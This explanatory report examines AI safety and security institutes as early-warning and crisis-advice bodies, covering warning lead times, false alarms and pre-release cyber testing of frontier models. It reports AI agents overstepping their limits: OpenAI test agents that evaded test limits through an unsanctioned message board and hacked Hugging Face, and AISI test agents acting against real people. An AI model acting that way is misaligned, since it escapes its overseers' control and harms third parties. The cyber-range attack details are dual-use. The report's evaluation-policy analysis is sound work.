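# AI safety and security institutes as early-warning and crisis-response bodies

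## The institutes and the part they play in government

AI safety and security institutes are small technical bodies inside governments. They test advanced AI models and advise officials on the results. Britain opened the first in November 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, counted similar organisations in ten other countries. A minister might turn to such a body to find out what a new AI model can do, or to understand an incident while it is still happening.

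On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British Prime Minister, appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who chair other parliamentary committees. A few days earlier, a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had taken services offline. The directors of Britain's institute had written to Burnham the day before the hearing, and LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he read passages of their letter aloud. They believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham had much less information about the cyberattack. He told the MPs that its speed and nature pointed to AI tools, and that investigations had gone on over the weekend. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street's account of the session, names neither a model nor an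 attacker.

### What an institute is, and what it isn't

An AI institute evaluates advanced AI and reports to officials but, unlike a regulator, usually has no power to license or ban a model. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) compares this work with car safety, where US government researchers crash vehicles with dummies inside, publish the data and then prescribe national standards. An AI institute does something like the crash test but does not prescribe standards. The UK institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), said the new body would not certify any system as "safe" and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". The developer still decides what to do with a model, even if the institute's staff find something alarming.

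The line between an institute and an intelligence agency is less clear. Intelligence agencies collect secrets about people and states, including who means harm and how close they are to being able to do it. Institute staff study the AI models those people might use, mostly with the cooperation of the companies that built them. But some of the tests need secret knowledge too, because no one can judge a model's advice on weapons without knowing what works. The department gave this as its reason why only governments could run national security evaluations. People also move between the two kinds of organization. Adam Beaumont, who served as interim director of the British institute, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency.

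Cyber response centres take reports of attacks and help the victims. Britain's is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which ministers call the national technical authority for cyber security. Burnham was citing reports to the NCSC when he told MPs that November had brought more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined. An institute may well know more about the model behind an attack, but a victim such as a hospital has no particular reason to contact it.

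### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government assembled in the summer of 2023. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, made the team permanent as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, as the first global AI Safety Summit closed. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the team as the first in any G7 government able to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. Its stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. That is an unusual aim for a research body, and in effect it promises ministers advance warning. The department wrote that it expected evaluations to "act as an early warning system for some of the most concerning risks". It gave the institute three functions: evaluating AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information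 between companies, governments and the public.

In February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, but its stated priorities did narrow. In 2023 they had included biased outputs and discrimination, whereas the 2025 announcement ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. The announcement also added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

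In July 2026 Burnham broke up AISI's parent department, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which serves the Prime Minister and his Cabinet (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). AISI's own website still named the old department months later. The move probably helps test results reach the Prime Minister faster. It also puts the testers in the same department as the officials responsible for spreading AI through the civil service, and the two groups won't always want the same findings publicised.

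### The American centre

The US body has had three names in three years. President Biden's administration set it up in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, shifted its focus towards American competitiveness and threats from foreign AI. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, and that autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence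 (CAISSI).

The centre's latest renaming left its stated role almost unchanged. NIST (2025) described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. The current description, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses the same sentence but replaces "AI" with "SI". By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Its condition has since worsened. In November the Associated Press found that the centre had no permanent leader and no longer published its research, and that its officials had been informally asked to report to a White House office.

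### The EU office and the international network

The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024, within the directorate-general that handles digital policy. The office only partly fits the definition of an AI institute. Its technical staff evaluate general-purpose models, as their British and American counterparts do, but it also supervises the makers of those models under the EU AI Act, which lets the Commission demand information and impose fines. It is the only one of the three bodies that is part of a regulator, and comparisons with the other two need to account for this difference.

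The institutes also work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which governments agreed to form at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI shares methods with its counterparts through the network and has separate agreements with individual countries. One with Australia, which ministers announced in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* in May 2026, covers information on the capabilities of new models and makes staff exchanges possible. Demand for such cooperation seems to have grown that spring. In April, AISI tested Claude Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said afterwards that many countries wanted to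 learn from AISI's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps for a user, typically with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An evaluation is a structured test of a model or agent. In 2023, the department sorted the subjects of evaluations into four groups: abilities that would help someone misuse the system, wider harms to society, the strength of the system's own protections, and abilities or tendencies that could lead to people losing control of it.

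Safeguards are the technical measures developers use to try to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. Edwards reported that developers often reduce or remove them before giving a model to the American centre. They do this because safeguards can fail, and a government wants to know what the model could do without them.

Safeguards matter even less for open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, anyone can run the model, alter it and remove its protections without the developer knowing. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

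Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within the company, whether or not the model is later released to the public. It is easy to overlook because most public debate is about launches. But it was central to the directors' letter to Burnham, because AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and this work happens before the new models go on sale.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm or unauthorised action, and a near miss is an event that could have done so. In October 2026, US agencies settled on a narrower term, "control incident", for a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that breaches limits set by its operator. The standard example is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing got past the limits on the test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face,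 a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, gave that account in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter asking the AI minister for the government's view of it. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions looks different. If a person directed the AI tools in that attack, the tools did what their user wanted and it was misuse.

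### The five links of a warning

A government's response to a dangerous capability in a company's AI model depends on five steps. Somebody in government must get access to the model, detect the danger, interpret it, and report the finding to a person with authority, who must then be able to act.

Institutes first need access to models. Britain's AISI gets it before release under voluntary agreements, so it depends on developers' goodwill. In September 2026, AISI reported Anthropic's position that nobody outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. By October, AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he also warned about relying on other people's technology.

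Evaluators can miss dangers even when they have access to the model. The department conceded in 2023 that they may not find the limits of a system's abilities and sometimes underestimate them. AISI's directors also told Burnham that signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, might appear only once the process had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a report by Politico.

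Interpretation is the step from a test result to a statement about the world. Testing showed that Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. A minister would also need to know which real systems were exposed, who could get hold of the model, and how soon, and test scores don't include that information. The interpreter also has to convey doubt without obscuring the conclusion. The directors made a fair attempt at this in their letter. They put their uncertainty in the same sentence as their conclusion, and wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

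Britain looks strongest at getting findings to decision-makers. In August 2025 the then Prime Minister made AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, his AI adviser, with a direct line to him (UK government, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, 2025). The letter of November 2026 took a day to reach Parliament. In Washington, members of Congress were asking by August why CAISSI's public reports had stopped. Congress was no longer getting the findings, though they may still have reached the White House.

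Burnham answered the letter by announcing a Cabinet committee on AI, asking companies to be open about risks, and seeking an agreement among the G20 countries during Britain's presidency in 2027. These steps may be sensible, but none of them would delay a particular model, and Burnham himself acknowledged that the world could not wait for the G20 leaders to meet in November 2027.

The warning fails if any one of the five links fails. In an invented example where each link holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain holds 0.9⁵ of the time, or about 59%. Perfect detection would raise that only to 66%, and losing access would reduce it to zero. A government that spends all its effort on better tests can therefore gain little extra warning, even if the tests become excellent.

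The arithmetic is slightly too pessimistic because it covers only one route by which warnings reach ministers. They also hear about AI dangers from developers, allies and the press. Onwurah, for example, wrote about the Hugging Face attack on the basis of what had been "widely reported". But news of that kind tends to arrive after the event, and an institute is meant to warn ministers beforehand.

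### Advice once a crisis has begun

Advising during a crisis is a different job from giving early warning. Warning work usually starts from a known model, with the developer's help and days or weeks to run tests. In a crisis the harm is already under way, and it may be unclear which model is involved, or whether AI is involved. The evidence is in the victim's network and the developer's logs, and another body, often the cyber response centre, is in charge. Ministers need someone who can tell them within hours what conclusions the technical facts support and which response might make matters worse. A team that is very good at measuring models could have little practice at giving this kind of advice.

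AISI's founders gave crisis response little space. It was not one of the institute's three functions in 2023, and the closest thing to it was an item in a list of possible activities, giving parts of government the technical support "to understand and respond to AI systems". AISI has since gone further, and reports running exercises and briefings with national security partners to help officials "coordinate faster during crises". After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the cause, asked the department for an expert-led review of the lessons, and had the Cabinet Secretary commission a check of every department's cyber defences. Downing Street did not announce a role for AISI in any of these.

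## What makes a warning timely and usable

A warning is a judgement that a particular harm has become likely enough to need a decision, delivered to someone who can make that decision while it still matters. This definition is narrower than everyday use. AI institutes also forecast, monitor and publish, and this work can inform a warning, but a minister who has received a forecast or a set of test scores hasn't necessarily been warned.

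A forecast is an estimate of what will happen and, unlike a warning, needs no recipient. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the hardest simulated company network it had built, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. By the start of December, two OpenAI models had done it. AISI had raised its forecasts of cyber progress throughout the year, but they were still too low, as CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports. Bad forecasts harm warning indirectly, because people use them to decide how long they can put off preparing.

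Monitoring is repeated measurement. AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, drew on two years of tests and put AI models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks at around 50%, up from under 9% in 2023. The technology department's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the Trends Report deliberately made no policy recommendations. A minister could therefore read it and take no action without ignoring any advice.

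Public disclosure informs everyone at once, including attackers. In August 2026 OpenAI, citing transparency, announced a possible jump in the cyber abilities of its upcoming models. The announcement informed officials, but no particular official had to respond to it.

In April 2026 the British government sent business leaders an open letter citing AISI's finding that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously. WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* lists the steps the letter recommended, such as a government code of practice for boards and a certification scheme against common attacks. The letter counts as a warning because it recommended actions to specific recipients, but it is a borderline case because it could not specify when an attack would come.

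### Strategic and tactical warning

Intelligence analysts distinguish between strategic warning, which means telling a decision-maker that a danger is growing, and tactical warning, which means telling them that a specific attack is about to happen. Cynthia Grabo, a US intelligence analyst, built her handbook *Anticipating Surprise* (written in the early 1970s and published in 2002) around strategic warning, which she regarded as the proper work of national intelligence. She saw tactical warning as closer to an operational matter, such as a radar crew spotting aircraft.

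A government can use strategic warning to hire people, replace old systems and rehearse, and tactical warning to take immediate steps such as disconnecting a server. Strategic warning usually leaves more time, but it is easier to put off because it contains no particular reason to act today rather than tomorrow.

Britain had strategic warning of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026. Martin (2026) recounts in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in them shortly before the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The NCSC was right about the trend, but its general statement gave the department no date or target. The NCSC also noted that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, so ordinary precautions were worth taking even without a date.

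An AI institute is much better placed to give strategic warnings than tactical ones. Its staff can measure what a model can do and how fast that is changing, but they cannot learn from tests which criminal group is targeting which hospital.

The historical literature mostly attributes failed warnings to causes other than a failure to see the danger. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) showed that American officials had considerable evidence of Japanese intentions before the attack of December 1941. The important signals were mixed with many irrelevant or misleading ones, and they became obvious only afterwards. Washington also sent warnings to Hawaii. On 27 November the Navy told its commander there to treat its message as a war warning, and the Army sent a warning of its own. General Walter Short, who commanded the Army's forces in Hawaii, thought the main danger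 was sabotage, so his aircraft were parked close together, where guards could watch them easily. This made them easy targets for the air attack ten days later.

Short received a warning and acted on it, but he prepared for the wrong event. The political scientist Richard Betts generalised from cases like this in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He argued that in the best-known intelligence failures, the worst mistakes were made most often by the leaders who received the analysis, sometimes by the analysts, and seldom by the people who collected the information. The leaders already had firm expectations, the evidence was ambiguous, and responding was expensive.

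Historians write books about disasters, and a warning that led to sensible precautions may leave nothing to write about, so we can't use these cases to estimate what share of all warnings fail because nobody responds. But they do show that this failure is common among the catastrophes, and its mechanism isn't peculiar to war. Grabo concluded that a warning doesn't exist for the policymaker until someone has conveyed it. This means that publishing a technical report, however alarming, is only part of an AI institute's job.

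### Lead time must exceed response time

Even a minister who believes a warning and understands it needs time to do something. Lead time, L, is the interval between the moment the decision-maker receives the warning and the moment the harm occurs. Response time, R, is how long it takes to decide, to act, and for the action to take effect. The warning can prevent the harm only if

L > R.

If L is smaller than R, the warning comes too late for that response, though it may still reduce the damage. R depends on what the recipient wants to do, so the same warning can be timely for one response and too late for another.

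The British government has published one useful value for R. On 12 October 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix identified weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

Suppose a developer gives AISI a model 14 days before release, testing takes four days, and analysis and briefing take two more. The minister hears the result on day six, eight days before release. Suppose also that harm could begin on the day of release. Under the old 50-day process, officials would finish fixing the relevant weaknesses 42 days after release. Under the new eight-day process, they would finish on release day, but only if they started immediately after the briefing.

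The White House has asked American developers to hand over their most powerful models 30 days before release, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. That would leave 24 days after the same testing and briefing, more than enough for an eight-day process but still far too few for a 50-day one.

A warning can still be useful after a closed model is released. Companies normally release closed models, whose weights they keep private, with safeguards and monitoring that an attacker has to get around. An open-weight model of similar ability removes that obstacle, and nobody can recall the copies. The interval between the two releases is a second kind of lead time, which AISI has measured.

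AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares open and closed models on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from February, a gap of four months. On the longer attacks it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI calls this gap of four to seven months "preparation time" for defenders.

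The table compares these intervals with the two response times. A month is counted as 30 days, and the minister is assumed to hear the result eight days before a closed model's release (24 days in the second row).

| Harm begins when | Lead time | Margin if fixing takes 50 days | Margin if fixing takes 8 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| the closed model comes out, after a 14-day test window | 8 days | 42 days too late | none |
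| the closed model comes out, after a 30-day test window | 24 days | 26 days too late | 16 days |
| an open-weight equivalent follows 4 months later | 128 days | 78 days | 120 days |
| an open-weight equivalent follows 7 months later | 218 days | 168 days | 210 days |

Even the old 50-day process would have been fast enough to meet the longer deadline set by open-weight copies, where the bigger danger is probably that nobody starts the process. Cutting it to eight days therefore matters most just before and after a closed release, when attackers might defeat the safeguards or steal access.

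Both inputs are less certain than they appear in the table. Narayan did not say whether eight days was an average or how serious the weaknesses were. An average could include a few systems that take months, and an attacker needs only one of them. The eight days also exclude the time it takes to find a weakness. The government has made some use of its head start to search for weaknesses. Its cyber coordination centre ran internal events at which staff used frontier models to find more than 400 flaws in public sector IT, which officials then patched.

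AISI treats the seven-month figure for the lag as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. The short end of the range has some outside support. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American centre under its previous name, also matched the model's cyber abilities to those of a closed model from February. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so the true gap could be smaller. It could also grow, since closed models made unusually large jumps in April 2026 and the testers warned that their result did not predict whether open developers would repeat them. When an open equivalent arrives, it may well be cheap to use. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

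Some responses, such as replacing an old benefits system, take years and won't fit into any of these windows. For some attacks, eight days is far too slow. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, advised organisations in December to patch within hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). His advice concerned a different interval, the time between a weakness in an internet-facing system becoming known and somebody exploiting it. A capable model shortens that interval for every attacker who uses it.

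A recipient can also meet the condition by lengthening L. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would delay the next stage in developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. A release delay of that length would exactly cover the 42-day shortfall in the first row. However, the decision to delay rests with developers, and British ministers can only request it.

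### False alarms and a minister's trust

An institute could warn earlier if it accepted weaker evidence, but it would then be wrong more often. Even a good test can produce surprisingly many false alarms.

Suppose an institute carries out 1,000 checks over several years, each to see whether a model is about to make some serious harm likely. In 10 cases, it is. The test is right 90% of the time whether or not the danger is real, so it catches nine of the ten real dangers but also wrongly flags 99 of the 990 harmless cases. Of the 108 warnings the minister receives, nine, or one in twelve, are real.

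In symbols, let p be the share of cases that are dangerous (the base rate), s the share of real dangers the test catches, and f the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. The probability that a warning is real is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099) ≈ 8%.

The harmless cases are so numerous that even a small error rate among them swamps the real ones.

If each warning has an eleven-in-twelve chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that the first eight are all false is (11/12)⁸, or about 50%. A minister could easily spend a whole term in office without seeing one come true. By the ninth, she'll probably ask for more evidence before acting, which adds to R just when the institute is trying to lengthen L. Something like this happened in Israel in 1973. The army raised its readiness in the spring, at considerable expense, for an Egyptian attack that didn't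 come. In October, with Egyptian and Syrian forces massing, the government put off full mobilisation until the morning of the attack.

A one-in-twelve warning is still worth acting on every time if the response would cause less than a twelfth of the loss it would prevent. Patching servers easily meets that standard in many cases. Taking a welfare service offline might not, and demanding that a company hold back a model probably wouldn't on this evidence alone. An institute can protect its credibility by recommending easy responses to weak warnings and reserving disruptive ones for strong evidence.

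It can also test again. If a second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first, about eight real warnings and ten false ones remain, so nearly half the warnings that reach the minister are now real. But a second test misses one more real danger, on average, and delays the warning by however many days it takes. The 14-day example above left no spare time, so a second round of testing would push the fixes past release day. Assuming independent errors is also optimistic, because two tests by the same team may well share a blind spot.

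The 1% base rate was the most pessimistic assumption in the example. If 200 of the 1,000 checks concerned real dangers, the same test would produce 180 true alarms and 80 false ones, and a minister could trust most of them. Given how cyber abilities advanced in 2026, the true base rate for cyber dangers is probably well above 1%.

False alarms often come from what people infer from a test result, not from the test. A model that breaks into a simulated network may not be able to do the same to a real organisation. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's list of the remaining obstacles: an attacker must get past the model's safeguards, gain a first foothold in the network, and avoid or outrun the people defending it. A warning that omits these obstacles is more likely to turn out false, even if every test score in it is correct.

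### The warnings of late November 2026

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, AISI's directors, wrote to Andy Burnham on Sunday 29 November, three days after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Downing Street published the letter the following afternoon, and Burnham read parts of it to MPs the same day. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was accelerating. LBC reports that they called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether it would lead to recursive self-improvement. They nevertheless thought that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times, and that current safety techniques had "significant limitations". They therefore concluded that AI could advance beyond human control.

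This is a fairly clear example of strategic warning. It went to the person with the most authority in the country, it gave reasons, and the directors were candid about their doubt. But it is less usable than it might have been, because the passages Burnham read out give no date or probability, and "could" covers anything from a remote chance to an even one. Without even a rough date for the harm, nobody can work out L, and so nobody can say which responses would be quick enough. The directors may have been right not to invent a number they couldn't defend. The NCSC was more specific when it advised that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered cyberattack on its critical national infrastructure within two years. An official can budget for that because it specifies a kind of event, a kind of target and a period.

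Waiting for a more specific warning may not work here. The directors had also told Burnham that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only once it had begun. If so, a tactical warning would leave almost no time to act, and any response that takes time to prepare would have to start from the strategic warning he already had.

Burnham responded quickly, at least in public. He told MPs the next day that the world was at a "tipping point" between a technology that did good and one that created significant harm, though he said it was not "all doom" and he didn't wish to be alarmist. But the G20 agreement he proposed, a "Manchester compact", would have to wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. If cyber capabilities keep doubling every four months, they will double three times before that summit, an eightfold increase.

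Burnham had not always been so receptive. When he was about to take office that summer, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. In November, Burnham told the MPs that he'd had to be persuaded to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had. So by the time the letter came, he was not the unpersuadable leader Betts describes. It is hard to say how much credit AISI deserves, since the attack on a government department a few days earlier would have focused anyone's attention.

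The timing of the institute's other message that week, about cyberattacks, is easier to check. AISI tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, OpenAI launched the model in mid-November, and the findings came out on 1 December, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The model broke into a simulated network in every attempt. AISI saw no evidence that the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow, The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports.

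For a company running its own network, this came about two weeks after the release, too late to be an early warning of it. Burnham probably knew the result before the public did. The press accounts don't give the date he learned it, but AISI had finished its runs 16 days before the directors wrote to him, and it would be strange if he had gone into the hearing without knowing. That wouldn't by itself make the warning early, because his speech to MPs was not the harm that anyone needed to prevent.

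Even a phone call to Downing Street on the evening of 13 November would have given only a few days' warning before the release, less than the eight days government departments need to fix a known weakness. The finding was early, however, relative to open-weight models of comparable cyber ability, which Haigh expected during 2027 on the basis of a lag of four to six months. He also put the test result in terms an organisation could use. He thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could already break into some British companies' networks unaided, and he told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

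The remaining time may be shorter than "during 2027" suggests, because the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, also broke into the network in every run it completed. If the lag of four to seven months runs from that launch, an open-weight equivalent could appear between January and April 2027, so defenders reading the findings on 1 December had one to four months left. That is enough time to patch, but Haigh also told them to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that nobody can patch or monitor, and many organisations will need more than four months to replace one.

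## What testing before release can tell a government

AISI's findings about GPT-6.2 Astra came from pre-release testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before the developer makes it generally available. Such testing is an AI institute's best chance of learning about a danger before attackers do. How much a minister can conclude from a test depends on how the testers ran it, and errors can arise at several stages.

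### From agreement to briefing

The developer first has to agree to the test. In May 2026 the American centre, then still CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators examine models before and after release. CAISI said the agreements also supported testing in classified environments, which matters when evaluators need secret information to judge an answer. The centre had counted more than 40 evaluations by that month, but the total doesn't show how thorough they were or how many took place before release.

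The developer then supplies the model, often with weakened safeguards, because testers can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have carried out the request. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters turned off. The institute has tightened its security since July 2026, when agents in one of its tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

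Testers don't necessarily see the model that customers will get. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. A snapshot is a copy of the model from one moment in its development, and the developer can keep training the model afterwards.

Little is public about how long testers get. AISI's runs on GPT-6.2 Astra, shortly before its launch, took four days, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The median attack in that test took 15.4 hours. At that pace, twelve attempts run one after another would take about 185 hours, nearly twice the 96 hours in four days, so AISI must have run some of them at the same time. Four days is also far too short to design a substantial new test, so testers depend on the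 tests they have already built.

The AI Security Institute chooses its tests by working backwards from possible harms. *Our Research Agenda* explains that staff and security partners, including the NCSC, identify ways AI could contribute to a serious cyberattack, define the abilities this would take, and build tests of them. By May 2025 they had more than 80 automated cyber tests. A typical short test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a small system and find a hidden piece of text. The longest are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which each step of an attack opens the way to the next. The results won't show a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for.

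Elicitation means getting the model to perform as well as it can. A language model by itself only produces text, so testers connect it to scaffolding, software that lets it run commands and read the results. They also limit how much computing it may use. AISI has found that its automated tests often miss the upper limit of a model's abilities, so specialists in hacking and AI also work with the model by hand. They measure how much human help it needs to finish a task.

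Password-recovery tasks are easy to score because the model either finds the password or doesn't, but written answers take more judgement. AISI used another language model to sort replies to requests for help with crime into substantial help, insubstantial help or refusals. Testers also need a human comparison to interpret the scores. On AISI's sets of science questions, people with PhDs or similar experience answered 38% correctly in biology and 48% in chemistry. For cyber ranges, the comparison is usually the time a professional would need.

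The developer learns about the weaknesses, ideally in time to fix them. In one round of work on OpenAI's safeguards, AISI sent the company more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI built special configurations of its product so that AISI could test further. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to retrain its classifiers, the programs that check for forbidden requests.

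Officials get the findings too. CAISI convened the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the US government, whose members may take part in the tests as well as comment on them. In Britain, the results go to national security partners and inform policy, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), which sets no deadline for telling a minister about an alarming result.

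### The 32-step attack

In The Last Ones, an AISI cyber range, a model must take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. Human professionals would need about 20 hours, according to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks*. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not made generally available, became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that it also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges.

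AISI tested the model again in May, using a newer checkpoint (a later saved version). This checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

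Ten attempts is a small sample, so the last column of the table shows which true success rates are compatible with each result at 95% confidence. The final two rows come from Zero Energy, the harder range that AISI reported on in December.

| Model | Range | Successful attempts | Compatible true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
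| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The improvement from three successes to six could be luck. If we shuffled the nine successes at random among the 20 attempts, the newer checkpoint would get six or more nearly one time in five. Its success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved, since no model had succeeded on it before.

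Small changes in skill can also produce large changes in how often a model completes a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of one another, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of individual steps to finish 30% of its attempts (0.963³² ≈ 0.3), and at 98.4% to finish 60%. The steps actually vary in difficulty, but the effect still occurs. A model that gets slightly more reliable can suddenly start completing attacks it used to fail partway through, and a government that looks only at completed attacks will see the change late. This is a good reason to report the average number of steps completed as well, as AISI did.

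The AI Security Institute (AISI) used its shorter tasks to estimate in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then well exceeded that trend, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they began a faster one.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its next range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Earlier ranges had a weak path built in for models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as having no planted route, so a model had to find weaknesses the builders didn't know about. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design.

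Help Net Security describes the network's defences. The company's general business, system management and research each have a separate installation of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for controlling who can log in to what, so an attacker who takes over one doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software on the computers looks for signs of attack.

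The model began on a machine loaded with hacking tools but had no login details. AISI told it to obtain the password hash of the main administrator account in the research part of the network, but gave it no hints about how. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often use it in place of the password itself.

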